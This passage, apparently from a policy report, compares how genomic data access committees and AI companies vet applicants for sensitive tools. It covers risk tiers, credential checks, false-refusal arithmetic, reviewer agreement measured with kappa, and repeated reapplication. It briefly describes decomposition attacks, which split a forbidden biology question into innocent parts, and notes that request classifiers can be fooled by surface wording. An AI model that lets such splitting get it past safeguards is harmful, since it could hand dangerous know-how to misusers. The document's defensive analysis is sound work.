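The main argument for checking who the applicant is is that biologists can't yet reliably predict whether a new protein will be harmful, so a filter that judges each output will miss some harmful ones. The applicant's institution has already hired and trained the researcher and supervises the work. It also has a reason to be careful, because the host can cut it off if it keeps vouching for people who cause problems. Feldman and colleagues point to the US Select Agent Program, which controls work with dangerous pathogens in roughly this way. The government decides who is legally barred, and registered laboratories control access day to day.

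Feldman and colleagues concede that a state could set up a front institution, that a genuine insider could misuse the tool slowly and carefully, and that none of this works for models anyone can download. The threat of cutting off a whole institution is also weak, because a large university might have hundreds of honest users and a host would hesitate to punish all of them for one person's misuse. If universities come to expect that hesitation, they have less reason to vet carefully.

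Carter and Butchello, whose framework already allows lighter vetting for hosted tools, put more of the checking on the developer or platform. They sort biological AI tools into four risk levels and match the checks to each level:

| Risk level | Example of a tool | Checks before a user may download the model | Checks if the developer hosts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predicts whether two proteins will interact | None | None |
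| 2 | General model of protein or genome sequences, not validated in experiments | Email or phone check; affiliation with a relevant institution or group | None |
| 3 | Designs variants of a gene-therapy virus that evade existing immunity | Also a call or government ID; evidence of belonging to the scientific community; a reason for using the tool | Same as a level 2 download |
| 4 | Trained on dangerous pathogens' genomes and validated with new experiments | Also a specific project, confirmed through grant papers, the institution or a colleague | Same as a level 3 download |

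Publications, conference talks or an ORCID record (a researcher's permanent ID number) can show that an applicant belongs to the scientific community. Companies that make DNA to order often have stricter checks than even level 4 for sequences that resemble a pathogen or toxin, such as requiring a biosafety officer's signature. Carter and Butchello think the milder level 4 checks are reasonable because a design on a screen is not yet a physical organism.

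They are more worried about fairness, because common signs of legitimacy favour established, well-funded institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. One interviewee wanted a person, not an automated check, to assess what applicants submit. Another pointed out that some scientists may hesitate to identify themselves because they fear their research interests will expose them to funding cuts or intimidation.

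A third approach checks users only when they ask certain questions, so most users are never checked. In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025), the model answers basic biology questions for everyone, but answers questions that could be either innocent or harmful only if the user has the right credential. In one example, instructions for editing genes with CRISPR require an ID check, which costs less than two dollars per user. Questions about the surface proteins of viruses require a biosafety certificate.

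Asking for credentials on borderline questions is meant to stop what Wybitul calls decomposition attacks, in which someone splits a forbidden question into ordinary-looking parts and gets the full answer by asking each one. The check makes such attacks harder, and Wybitul estimates that even a crude rule covering every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. If the company asks for credentials only where it would otherwise have refused, a researcher who doesn't want to show ID is no worse off than before.

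An ID check and a biosafety certificate test different things, but neither tests good faith. Wybitul values the ID check mainly because it leaves a record and deters some people. A certificate shows that its holder can handle dangerous organisms competently, but that competence makes a malicious applicant more dangerous. Wybitul also acknowledges that linking names to questions creates a surveillance risk. Certificates don't exist everywhere, so Wybitul proposes manual approval for people who can't get one.

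Marshall and colleagues, who favour opening dual-use biology to verified scientists, list the practical problems with any such scheme. Users may share their credentials, and impostors may fake them. Oversight varies between institutions, and verifying who someone is doesn't reveal what they intend.

Hardware keys make stolen passwords much less useful, and a live selfie makes it harder to apply with somebody else's passport. Nothing stops an approved member from typing in a friend's questions, though the company would know whose account to close. To judge intent, an AI company can look at the applicant's earlier requests, as a bank looks at a customer's past transactions. A genomic committee has no such record. But a careful attacker can wait and build up an innocent history, and reading old conversations intrudes on honest applicants' privacy.

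### How often a refusal is a mistake

Most of the people refused by even a good check will be honest, because nearly all applicants are honest. Suppose 10,000 people apply, 10 of them malicious, and the check stops 90% of the malicious applicants but wrongly refuses 5% of the rest. It would then refuse 9 malicious applicants and about 500 honest ones. These figures are invented and fairly optimistic about the check's accuracy.

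| | Applicants | Refused | Admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Legitimate | 9,990 | about 500 | about 9,490 |
| Total | 10,000 | about 509 | about 9,491 |

One malicious applicant gets in. Of the roughly 509 people refused, 9 are malicious, which is under 2%. In general, if *p* is the share of applicants who are malicious, *d* the share of those that the check stops and *f* the share of legitimate applicants that it wrongly refuses, then

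share of refused applicants who are malicious = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

With *p* at 0.001, *d* at 0.9 and *f* at 0.05, this comes to about 0.018.

The check is still useful, because it reduces the share of malicious people from one in 1,000 applicants to about one in 9,500 of those admitted. But a refusal is very poor evidence that somebody is dangerous. If companies pooled the names of everyone they had refused, the list would hold about 55 legitimate applicants for each malicious one. The shared list that Feldman and colleagues propose would avoid this problem, because it would record people who had lost access for misuse, not people who had been refused it.

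Catching more attackers hardly changes this. If the check stopped 99% of malicious applicants, they would still make up only about 2% of those refused. Cutting wrongful refusals from 5% to 1% would raise that share to about 8% and let in 400 more legitimate applicants. But a company worried about engineered viruses might care far more about the one attacker who got in than about the 500 legitimate applicants it turned away, and might accept more wrongful refusals to keep that attacker out.

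Anthropic lets refused applicants reapply after seven days, which complicates the calculation. If each attempt were independent and had the same odds, a malicious applicant who tried three times would have a 27% chance of getting in, and only one or two of the 9,990 legitimate applicants would fail all three times. But attempts aren't independent, because an honest researcher without a certificate will probably fail again for the same reason, while an attacker can come back with better paperwork. Reapplying therefore helps most when the applicant made an honest mistake, such as giving a broken link or using the wrong account, and least when they can never meet a criterion.

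### Three applicants who fit badly

The same criteria put some honest applicants at a large disadvantage, most clearly independent researchers. Without an institution, they have nobody to register them with NIH and no signing official, so dbGaP is closed to them. European committees have more freedom, but EGA considers it best practice to release data only to people with an institutional email address.

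AI companies do better here. An independent researcher can get Anthropic's Defense Access with little more than a photo ID and a description of the work, but individuals can't apply for Red Team Access, even if they have found many serious flaws. OpenAI makes a few exceptions for individuals in its higher tier.

Under the vouching scheme, an institution could sponsor an independent researcher and take responsibility for the work. Feldman and colleagues would treat an institution's refusal to sponsor someone as a further sign of risk. That seems unfair, since a university may decline simply because it gains nothing and could be blamed later. They also argue that someone without an affiliation has little need for such tools, because most biological designs are useless until somebody tests them in a laboratory. That argument is decent in biology but fails in security, where one person with a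 laptop can find a flaw, prove that it is real and report it.

A small foreign laboratory with an unfamiliar institution can apply to dbGaP if no rule bars its country and it registers with the NIH grants system, as many foreign organisations have done. It then needs a sufficiently senior scientist, a signing official and an IT director, and a team of five may struggle to fill these roles with three different people. The proposals for AI access could be even harder for it to meet. They treat US federal research funding as a sign of trustworthiness, which a foreign laboratory is less likely to have, and its country may not issue a biosafety certificate that a US company recognises.

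Several of the checks Carter and Butchello suggest would suit such a laboratory better. A reviewer could hold a video call, look at the laboratory's website, ask for a reasonable explanation of the work and speak to a second person who knows the project. These checks take a reviewer's time, which is probably why companies prefer certificates. Anthropic's route for smaller testing firms shows that a company can write an alternative into its rules, but that route still requires two certified testers. A firm with one excellent tester and no CVE credit or accreditation doesn't qualify.

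Contractors are hard to place because they work with several institutions and don't fully belong to any of them. dbGaP counts people as internal collaborators only if they have an official appointment at the researcher's institution. A collaborator at another institution must file a separate request, using the same project title and research statement so that the committee can review the two together. A self-employed statistician has no institution through which to file such a request.

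Anthropic has a similar rule for companies that hire outside testers. The testing firm must apply for itself, because the client can't share its own approval. This makes sense, since the firm's staff will be using the model. But a freelance penetration tester applying as an individual can get only Defense Access, which doesn't cover penetration testing. The tester could get around this by registering a company, earning a CVE credit in its name and applying as a firm. They would then be eligible for a tier that is closed to individuals, even though their skills and intentions hadn't changed.

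## Judging the stated purpose

After checking the applicant, a genomic committee reviews the project. Its main job is to decide whether the applicant's research use statement fits the dataset's data use limitation. The institution that supplied the data wrote that limitation to match the participants' consent forms.

Data access committees usually don't judge the quality of a project. University Health Network, a Toronto hospital group, has a *Policy for processing data access requests* for the data it shares through EGA. Its committee asks for a brief summary of the research but explicitly does not peer review the science. It checks whether the donors would probably recognise the project as the biomedical research they agreed to.

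NIH's *Points to Consider in Developing Effective Data Use Limitation Statements* (2015) defines standard data use limitations. "General research use" allows any research, including work on intelligence or ancestry. "Health/medical/biomedical" allows research on any disease but not on traits with no clear link to disease. "Disease-specific" allows research only on a named disease or related conditions. An institution can write its own wording if none of these fits, and it can add conditions, such as limiting use to non-profit organisations.

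NIH may refuse a project even if it fits the limitation. Under the current user agreement, it can do so if the project could seriously harm participants, the groups they belong to or US national security, or for any other reason it chooses.

### Three requests for diabetes data

NIH's *Points to Consider in Drafting Effective Data Use Limitation Statements* (2011) gives "Type 1 diabetes and its complications" as an example of a badly written limitation, because the committee has to work out which conditions count as complications. The improved version names kidney disease, cardiovascular disease, eye disease, nerve damage and death. It also allows research on related measurements such as blood pressure and body mass index.

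Suppose three researchers request a dataset with the improved wording. The first wants to find genetic variants that make kidney disease more likely in people with type 1 diabetes. Kidney disease is on the list, so the committee can approve the request quickly.

The second applicant wants to use the same genomes to study asthma. The committee should refuse because the participants did not agree to that use, even though the research might be excellent and might help more people than the kidney study.

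The third applicant wants to know why some people with type 1 diabetes develop depression. Depression isn't on the list of complications, but the limitation uses the word "include" before the list, so the listed conditions may only be examples. In unclear cases, NIH expects the applicant to justify the link and the committee to make a reasonable effort to assess it. One committee might accept evidence that depression is more common in people with diabetes, while another might want evidence that diabetes causes it. The applicant's wording could also affect the decision, since "psychological complications of diabetes" sounds closer to the consent terms than "the genetics of depression", even if both describe the same analysis.

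More careful drafting would settle this case but not every case. NIH gives the example of a limitation covering medical disorders "shown" to be more common in people with psychiatric disorders. A committee would still have to decide how much evidence is enough, and the answer might change as new studies come out.

NIH also described one large exception. Its committees would generally let researchers use disease-specific data to develop statistical methods or software, even if the tools would mostly serve research on other diseases. NIH reasoned that better tools would also help research on the original disease. An institution that disagreed had to rule out such work in the limitation itself.

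### The Data Use Ontology

Many requests are as easy to judge as the kidney and asthma examples. A computer could do part of the comparison if both texts used the same terms. The Data Use Ontology (DUO) is a standard vocabulary for this purpose. The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health, an international standards body, approved it in 2019.

DUO has two kinds of terms. Permissions cover the type of research allowed, such as health research or research on one disease. Modifiers add conditions, such as ethics approval or non-profit use. The 2023 version had five permissions and 13 modifiers and took disease names from a separate medical vocabulary.

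*The Data Use Ontology to streamline responsible access to human biomedical datasets* (Lawson, Cabili and colleagues, 2021) explains that the permissions form a hierarchy. Disease-specific research is a kind of health research, which is a kind of general research. A computer can therefore infer that a diabetes project may use a dataset open to all health research, but that a general health project may not use a dataset restricted to diabetes. A request matches if its purpose is the permitted use or a narrower kind of it, and if it meets every modifier.

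The Broad Institute, a genomics research centre in Massachusetts, has built this test into software called DUOS. The researcher picks terms that describe the project, and the software compares them with the dataset's terms and suggests a decision to the committee. In *Leveraging Algorithms to Improve Decision-Making Workflows for Genomic Data Access and Management*, Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues (2022) report that DUOS agreed with the human committee on all 51 requests in one comparison. They would still leave some cases to human reviewers, including purposes that are hard to put into codes, applicants without an institution and projects that could harm a community.

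DUO can express most of NIH's existing limitations. In *Aligning NIH's existing data use restrictions to the GA4GH DUO standard*, Lawson, Ghanaim and colleagues (2023) tried to translate 3,575 limitations from dbGaP into DUO. They fully translated 93% and partly translated another 3%. Of the 112 they could not translate, 41 named an area of research, such as ageing or smoking, instead of a disease, and another 40 named a loose group of disorders.

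The share of requests that software could safely decide is probably lower than 93%. About 1,300 of the limitations were disease-specific, and these can be hard to apply even once coded. In the diabetes example, software could reject the asthma study. But a hierarchy of disease types would not necessarily connect kidney disease to diabetes, because it is a complication of diabetes rather than a type of it. Someone would have to add each listed complication to the dataset's codes, and a person would still have to decide on the depression study. Lawson and colleagues sensibly plan to automate the least restrictive datasets first.

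A shared code also can't establish what participants meant. Some committees have read a consent form's ban on "commercial use" as excluding companies, while others have read it as excluding commercial projects, no matter who runs them. Whoever chooses the code for an old dataset has to pick one meaning, years after the participants signed.

### What AI companies use instead of consent

AI companies have no consent forms to check, so they compare applications with their own lists of approved uses. OpenAI's biology terms confine an organisation to the research described in its application, which must be consistent with the organisation's mission. A cancer institute that wants help with tumour genomics would pass this test easily, but a marketing firm that wants to study how influenza spreads would not. The organisation must tell OpenAI in writing if the answers in its application change in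 any important way, and a false answer is a breach of contract.

In genomics, the limits on use exist before the researcher applies, but under OpenAI's terms the approved use depends largely on the applicant's own description. This gives applicants a reason to be vague. "Computational biology for drug discovery" covers much more work than "designing antibodies against one malaria protein", and an honest laboratory may choose the broader wording because it doesn't know what it will need in six months. The mission test does little to narrow the approved use for a large university, whose mission covers nearly all of biology.

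OpenAI's specialist biology model, GPT-Rosalind, has an even broader test. According to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026), OpenAI reserved it for organisations that work to improve human health, do legitimate research and have strong security and governance. The first customers included Amgen and Moderna. The "beneficial use" principle on OpenAI's application form, *Request access*, concerns whether the organisation does legitimate scientific research, so a drug company would meet it whatever its employees later asked the model to do.

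Anthropic's clearest rule about purpose in its cyber programme separates an organisation's own security work from work for customers, which needs a second approval. A researcher's independent bug hunting counts as internal use if it follows the rules of a company's bug bounty programme.

An applicant offering a service explains how the service runs, who operates the model and what customers receive, and names a company officer who signs off. Anthropic also accepts applications for some defensive products, but only if customers can't direct the model or see its raw output.

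It is easier to establish who owns a system than what a user's motives are, so ownership is a practical criterion. But it doesn't separate safe work from dangerous work. A bank's own tester and an outside contractor might run the same attack on the same server, and only the contractor's firm would need the second approval.

Applicants for Specialized Access, the highest tier, face a stricter test of purpose because they must show that they need the extra access as well as that their work is legitimate. They must show that they have authority to test critical systems and describe what they can't do with Red Team Access.

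### Approving a project or a role

A genomic data access committee can usually tell what a project will involve before deciding on it. BioData Catalyst's *Submitting a dbGaP Data Access Request* gives a sample request in which researchers studying sickle cell disease want to reproduce a published analysis and calculate how long patients survive after a blood stem cell transplant. A committee reading this request would know which data the researchers will use and roughly what kind of result they will get.

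Users of an AI model can't describe their work that precisely. Suppose a Red Team Access group has 75 members who each send 40 requests a day, 250 working days a year. The group would send 750,000 requests a year, most of which nobody could have predicted. The company can't review them all in advance, so it has to approve a description of a project or role that covers them.

Genomic data systems distinguish between approving a user's role and approving a project. *Simplifying research access to genomics and health data with Library Cards* (2018) proposes a digital credential that confirms the user's role, followed by a separate check that the project fits the dataset's restrictions. AI programmes mostly approve users by role, with some limits on the kind of work they may do.

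Project-level approval gives the company something to compare later use with. If a laboratory has approval for a malaria vaccine project and someone using its account starts asking how to make influenza spread more easily, the mismatch is obvious, but it wouldn't be if the approval covered all "virology research". Project-level approval also ends when the project does, and it limits what an insider or someone with a stolen account can do without attracting attention.

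The main argument for role-level approval is that much legitimate work is unpredictable. A security analyst doesn't know in January what malware will turn up in March, and can't wait two weeks for an amended approval while an attacker is inside the network. If a company required project descriptions, analysts would write them broadly enough to cover any emergency, so the company would in practice still be approving roles, but with more paperwork.

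Lawson and colleagues propose moving genomics in the same direction. They would approve a researcher for a "data use profile", a set of permitted purposes, instead of one dataset at a time. The researcher would then automatically get access to any existing or future dataset that matched. A diabetes researcher, for example, wouldn't have to apply again for each new diabetes dataset. But like Anthropic's approvals for future models, the approval would cover datasets that no reviewer had yet seen. The risk is smaller for data, because each new dataset would still have its own limits on use.

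One objection to role-level approval is that a role covers far more than any one person needs to do. One reply is that classifiers can narrow what is allowed by checking each request. For example, a company could approve someone as a malware analyst and still have its classifier block requests to build new attack tools. Anthropic's tiers all include the same models, so they depend on distinguishing between requests in this way.

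This works when forbidden requests look different from permitted ones, but much less well when the difference lies outside the conversation. A penetration tester might ask for the same exploit, in the same words, to test a client's server or to break into a stranger's. A classifier can't verify that the client gave permission, so the company still has to take the tester's word for it.

Classifiers could do better if companies gave them the approved purpose along with the request. If a laboratory were approved to work on malaria, for example, a classifier could flag a long series of questions about influenza. But this would help only if the stated purpose named particular organisms and methods, and the filters that Wintermute and colleagues tested often seemed to react to surface wording. A user could also split unapproved work into questions that each looked consistent with the project.

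Role-level approval therefore suits everyday defensive security, where the work is urgent and varied. Project-level approval suits a small set of planned, high-risk work, such as experiments that might make a pathogen more dangerous or attacks on a live power grid. Responsible organisations already plan such work in detail and get written permission for it, so asking for the plan would add little delay.

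### Making false statements harder

Whether the company approves projects or roles, its reviewer reads a statement the applicant wrote. Someone planning misuse can read the list of approved uses and claim one of them. Genomic applicants have even more help, because dbGaP publishes the statements from approved requests and NCBI directs newcomers to them as examples. Dishonest applicants can also learn from these what a good statement looks like. The case involving ABCD, a study of brain development in American children, included misleading applications.

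Involving a second person makes lying harder. Under the current agreement, the researcher's institution certifies to NIH that the statement is "truthful and accurate", a promise missing from the 2015 version. The researcher can't also act as the signing official, so a dishonest researcher has to deceive a colleague or recruit one. But signing officials usually work in a university's research funding office and may not know enough science to spot a false description. A laboratory head or biosafety officer would be a better judge of whether the project is real.

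Publishing the approved purpose lets many more people check it. NIH posts the lay summary of each approved dbGaP project with the researcher's name, institution and full statement. NIH's *Controlled-Access Data Repository Guidebook* (2025) extended public posting of approved uses to all NIH controlled-access repositories from February 2026. A participant might notice a discrepancy, as might a colleague who knows that the researcher works on something else, or a scientist who later reads a paper that doesn't match the posted purpose.

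Neither OpenAI's biology terms nor Anthropic's guide to its cyber programme provides for a similar public list. Such a list could reveal a drug company's plans or show criminals whose accounts are worth stealing. AI companies could reduce both risks by publishing short summaries after a delay.

Checking publications works best against people who want to publish. NIH requires researchers to report their papers and presentations when they renew or close a project, so someone who used diabetes data for a forbidden study would have to hide the resulting paper or explain it. A criminal who wants an exploit has no reason to publish, and honest penetration testers usually keep their reports confidential. AI companies can learn more from documents that existed before the application, such as a grant, an ethics approval or a client's signed contract, because these show that somebody else had already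 reviewed the work or agreed to pay for it.

Follow-up questions take little effort and can test whether there is real work behind a project. A reviewer could ask what the team has already tried, where the model refused to help and what will happen to the results. Someone doing the work could answer in a few minutes. An impostor could use a chatbot to prepare convincing written answers, so a live call with a specialist would be a better test than an email. OpenAI can ask biology customers for more information before approval and throughout the access period, so it can repeat the questions later and compare the answers with how the customer has used the model.

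## Whether reviewers agree with one another

A committee could reasonably approve or refuse the request to use type 1 diabetes data to study depression. The decision may then depend more on who reviews the request than on the project itself.

Reviewers can be inconsistent in three ways. One reviewer may refuse the depression study in March and approve an identical one in September. Two members of the same committee may disagree about the same application. Two committees that hold data with the same consent terms may give the same researcher different answers.

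Reviewers who approve every request agree perfectly but let in every impostor, so agreement doesn't show that they are accurate. But when two reviewers give opposite answers to the same request, at least one is wrong, so the number of disagreements is a minimum for their combined number of errors, even if nobody knows who was right. This is useful because accuracy is hard to measure. A genomic committee can at least check its decisions against the consent form, but an AI company may never learn whether someone it approved meant harm, and it will rarely find out what a refused applicant would have done.

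### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the share of requests on which two reviewers give the same answer. This can be misleading if both approve nearly everything, because they would often agree by luck. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two reviewers judge the same 100 requests:

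| | B approves | B refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A approves | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| A refuses | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

The two reviewers agree on 85 of the 100 requests, so observed agreement is 0.85. Chance agreement is the agreement expected if each reviewer kept the same approval rate but chose at random which requests to approve. Both would then approve 0.88 × 0.87 = 0.766 of the requests and both would refuse 0.12 × 0.13 = 0.016, for a total of about 0.781. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.781) / (1 − 0.781), or about 0.31.

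That result is poor, even though the two reviewers agree 85% of the time, because they rarely refuse the same requests. Of the 20 requests that at least one of them refused, both refused only 5. They split on the other 15, and one of them must be wrong each time, so they made at least 15 mistakes between them.

Similar raw agreement can give a much higher kappa when reviewers' decisions are more evenly split. For *Online Gambling Detection Systems*, a review of published research, two people separately decided whether each of 53 studies qualified. They agreed on 49, including 15 they both excluded, which gave a kappa of 0.83. The same person was stricter in all four disagreements. A committee that found this pattern could correct it fairly easily by discussing how strict to be.

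Kappa can also understate how well reviewers agree. *Mobile health interventions for African adults with hypertension* reports low values at an early stage of screening studies and attributes them partly to how few studies qualified. If two reviewers approve every request, kappa is undefined, because chance agreement is 1 and the formula divides zero by zero. Anyone who publishes a kappa should therefore also publish the table of decisions it was calculated from.

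This problem is likely to arise in data access, where reviewers often approve most requests. According to *Data sharing in clinical trials*, reviewers approved 93% of 215 requests for data from one US cancer screening trial between 2012 and 2016, and 89% of 240 requests for data from another. They turned requests down mainly because the data couldn't answer the researcher's question.

Similar approval rates don't show that reviewers agree. If two reviewers judge the same 100 requests and each refuses a different 10, both approve 90%, but they agree on only 80 requests. Their kappa is −0.11, which means they agree slightly less often than expected by chance.

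Measuring agreement reliably also takes many requests. With 100, a rough 95% confidence interval for the kappa of 0.31 runs from about 0 to 0.63, so the reviewers might agree no more than they would by chance, or they might agree fairly well. With 1,000 requests in the same proportions, the interval would shrink to about 0.21 to 0.42. A committee with few requests could learn more by testing its members on borderline cases, although the result would apply to those cases and not to its usual work.

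### Evidence from genomic committees

There seems to be no published study comparing how several genomic committees judged the same request. Outsiders would struggle to make that comparison from existing records because, as Rahimzadeh and colleagues point out, most committee decisions aren't public.

*Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data* (Lawson, Rahimzadeh and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on how committees differ. It surveyed 35 committee members from six continents about their procedures between March and June 2022. Members' different interpretations of the data use terms were a common cause of delay according to 29% of respondents, while 71% blamed incomplete application forms.

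The 29% figure shows that members notice disagreements, but not how often they disagree or whether another committee would have reached a different decision. The sample is also small. The survey team recruited some respondents from a working group it leads on review standards, and members of that group probably care about consistency more than most. Jonathan Lawson also manages DUOS, the Broad Institute's matching software.

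The answers about procedure are more informative, because respondents only had to describe what their committees do:

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Who reviews a request? | Part of the committee 52%; full committee 37%; one member 11% |
| How does the committee decide? | Majority vote 41%; unanimous agreement 41%; the chair 15%; individual members 3% |
| How often does it consult the original consent form? | Always 19%; often 44%; rarely 25%; never 12% |
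| How long does a review take? | Up to a week 42%; two to three weeks 30%; four to five weeks 21%; more than six weeks 6% |

These differences could change a result even if every reviewer had the same judgement. Suppose each reviewer, deciding independently, has an 80% chance of approving a borderline request. Three reviewers voting by majority would approve it about 90% of the time, but only 51% of the time if they had to be unanimous. The gap would be smaller in practice because members talk before deciding.

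Whether a committee reads the consent form could matter just as much. Committees that never read it must rely on someone else's summary of what participants agreed to, and may miss a restriction that another committee would find.

Committees may also disagree about what their job is. The members and experts Shabani interviewed were unsure whether data access committees should judge politically or culturally sensitive research, such as work on ancestry, because they don't see them as ethics committees. One committee might therefore refuse an ancestry project on grounds that another would leave to an ethics board.

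Some research platforms send the same application to several committees, which comes closer to a direct test of agreement. *The Dementias Platform UK (DPUK) Data Portal* (Bauermeister, Orton and colleagues, 2020) describes a service that brokers access to health data, some of it genetic, from 42 studies. Between November 2017 and January 2019, the service forwarded 120 proposals as 396 requests to individual studies. Applicants withdrew 19 requests. Committees approved 45% of the other 377 and declined 21%. Another 21% lapsed because the applicant or the study had not replied after 200 days.

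Most of those refusals had little to do with judgement. In 49 of the 80, the study didn't have the requested data or the data weren't relevant to the proposed analysis. The other 31 refusals were about 8% of the requests. These totals don't show how often two committees disagreed about the same proposal, but the platform's operators could work that out from its records. That would be the most useful check on genomic-style review possible without a new experiment.

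A University of Edinburgh research team had a similar experience as an applicant. Rodriguez, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating re-identification risks scores in publicly available clinical trial datasets*, requested 86 datasets from 15 sources, all for one project on privacy risks, and obtained 76. In five cases the data holders refused because they didn't consider the project a valid reason for sharing, although other holders had accepted it. The comparison is imperfect because many of the datasets were open to almost anyone and the trials may have had different consent terms.

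Even when every committee approves a project, the conditions can vary. Learned, Durbin and colleagues (2019), in *Barriers to accessing public cancer genomic data*, describe collecting childhood cancer data from many repositories. One Canadian agency wanted to see any manuscript 30 days before the team submitted it to a journal, while an American children's hospital wanted a copy within 30 days of publication. A team with several approvals had to track different duties and deadlines for each one.

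### Common standards and matching software

The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health (GA4GH) set out to make reviews more consistent. In *Data Access Committee Review Standards (DACReS)*, Dove, Lawson and Rahimzadeh (2020) argued that committees had no standard criteria for applying their rules, which made inconsistent decisions more likely. They warned that overly strict committees hold back legitimate research, while overly lax ones expose participants to privacy risks.

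The resulting policy, *Data Access Committee Guiding Principles and Procedural Standards*, came out in 2021. According to GA4GH, it covers transparency, operating procedures, criteria for assessing applications, progress reports and the handling of data incidents. It separates essential requirements from desirable ones, so a small committee can see what to do first.

The standards mostly concern procedure. Edward Dove, one of the group's leaders, described this to GA4GH as an important first step towards aligning committees. Two committees could follow the standards fully and still disagree about whether depression is a complication of diabetes. In the 2022 survey, 82% of respondents' committees already had written procedures, but most institutions had written their own. Such procedures can make a committee's decisions more stable without making them more like another committee's.

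Software can improve consistency further, because DUOS gives the same answer every time it receives the same codes. *Next Generation Data Access Models* (Lawson, 2020) set out three questions for the DUOS trials: whether people could code a dataset's restrictions, whether they could code a researcher's purpose, and whether the software would then make the same decision as a human committee. By late 2020 the Broad Institute's committee had received more than 200 requests through DUOS, and six NIH committees had tested or piloted it.

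DUOS matched human decisions on all 51 requests in the comparison, which is encouraging, but the true mismatch rate could still be as high as about 6%. How much this result shows also depends heavily on how many requests the committee refused. If it had approved all 51, a program that approved everything would have matched every decision too. And a match between software and a committee doesn't show that two committees would agree with each other.

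People can still disagree about the codes. When Lawson and colleagues translated dbGaP's restrictions into the Data Use Ontology, they found about 5% unclear enough that they asked five experts, mostly chairs of NIH committees, to help settle them. Researchers' purposes can be just as ambiguous. If one person coded the depression study as diabetes research and another coded it as mental health research, DUOS could approve the first and reject the second while applying its rules correctly both times. The committee can check the codes, but that relies again on the human judgement that the software was supposed to make consistent.

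Committee members seem most willing to automate the easy decisions. In the survey by Lawson and colleagues, 29% were interested in automating decisions about data open to general research, but only 14% about data restricted to research on particular diseases. If committees followed these preferences, software would mainly handle the requests on which reviewers are least likely to disagree.

### What is public about AI companies' reviews

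Anthropic's guide to its Cyber Verification Program explains what evidence to send and how long a review should take. It doesn't include an approval rate, a breakdown of reasons for refusal or any test of whether reviewers agree.

The programme's evidence lists probably help reviewers agree, since two reviewers who look up the same firm in a public registry should find the same entry. But Anthropic warns applicants for Red Team Access that having the listed evidence doesn't guarantee approval, so its reviewers still have some discretion.

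Experts can agree about the facts of a case but disagree about what to do. In *From risk classification to clinical action*, a study of foot care for people with diabetes, five experts independently assessed 20 cases. All five agreed on the risk category of every case, but they all agreed about referral in only 11. Reviewers at an AI company might likewise agree that a security testing firm is small, genuine and certified, but disagree about whether to give it a model that writes exploits.

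Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access, its lowest tier, within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand is currently slowing Red Team reviews. It sets no target for Specialized Access. More than half of the genomic committees surveyed took at least two weeks.

Two days is enough to check an ID and a business registration number, but it leaves less time for a second person to read a doubtful application. A reviewer with a long queue may also become more lenient or more cautious as the day goes on. While Anthropic reviews a request for a higher tier, it gives applicants any lower tier they qualify for, so a slow or negative decision affects them less.

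An AI company could test its reviewers more easily than genomic archives could, because all its applications go to one organisation. It could give a random sample to a second reviewer who doesn't know the original decision. It could also return some old applications to the queue, with the names changed, to see whether the same reviewer gives the same answer months later. Anthropic and OpenAI could compare their decisions on a shared set of invented applications, which would reveal nothing about real customers.

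The scoring would need to account for the access tiers. If one reviewer would grant Red Team Access, a colleague who would grant Defense Access disagrees less than one who would refuse the applicant altogether. Ordinary kappa counts both disagreements equally, but a weighted kappa can count the smaller one less.

Publishing the decisions would let outsiders do some checking as well. ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com, a portal for drug-trial data, published the outcomes of 172 proposals it received between 2014 and 2017. *Ethics approval in applications for open-access clinical trial data* used them to test whether ethics approval made a difference. Reviewers approved 85% of proposals from applicants who said they needed ethics approval and 81% from those who said they didn't, including conditional approvals. AI companies could publish similar counts by tier and type of applicant without naming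 anyone.

### Applying again until a reviewer makes a mistake

Inconsistent reviews are more dangerous when applicants can keep reapplying. Anthropic lets applicants reapply after seven days and recommends doing so if something has changed or they have stronger evidence.

Suppose each review has a 5% chance of wrongly approving a malicious applicant, and each review is independent of the others. The chance of at least one approval in *n* attempts is

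1 − 0.95ⁿ

For ten attempts, this is about 40%. Ten attempts involve nine seven-day waits, which take nine weeks in total, or about twelve weeks if each review takes two days. With two-week reviews, as in the Red Team target, ten attempts would take about 29 weeks.

The increase from 5% to 40% comes from inconsistency between reviews. Suppose 5% of malicious applicants have forged documents good enough to fool every reviewer, and the other 95% fool nobody. The share who got in would then stay at 5% even if they all applied ten times. But if the 5% reflects luck, such as getting a tired or lenient reviewer, every new application is another chance to get in. Real mistakes probably have both causes.

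A company can largely prevent this by linking each application to the applicant's earlier ones. A reviewer who sees nine refusals can then ask what has changed and approve the tenth application only if new evidence answers the original objection.

Names and email addresses are easy to change, so repeat applications should be linked by something harder to replace, such as a government ID or a business registration number. Anthropic already collects both where they apply, and it allows only one application per organisation. It doesn't explain in its guide whether reviewers see earlier refusals. Linking by account alone would miss some repeat applicants, because a company's Claude account and its developer console account count as separate organisations, each with its own application.

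Linking could also make a wrongful refusal harder to undo. Most refused applicants are probably honest, and a reviewer who sees that a colleague said no may go along with it. One solution is to let the new reviewer decide without seeing the history, but require a second reviewer to agree before the company approves anyone it has previously refused.

With the same 5% error rate and independent reviewers, each later attempt would have a 0.25% chance of success. A malicious applicant's chance over ten attempts would fall from 40% to about 7%, most of it from the first attempt. If each reviewer would approve an honest applicant 95% of the time, that applicant would still have a 90% chance on the second try. The extra reviewer would take up some of the company's time, but only on repeat applications.

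A refused applicant can still go to another company that offers a similar model. Disagreement between AI companies is therefore a greater safety problem than disagreement between genomic committees, which usually control different data.

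## Who decides, and how a refusal can be challenged

An applicant who thinks a refusal was wrong needs someone other than the original decision-maker to review the request. Some genomic archives provide for this, but the AI programmes mostly don't, because the company that refuses an applicant also wrote the rules and sells the product the applicant wants.

### Four kinds of decider

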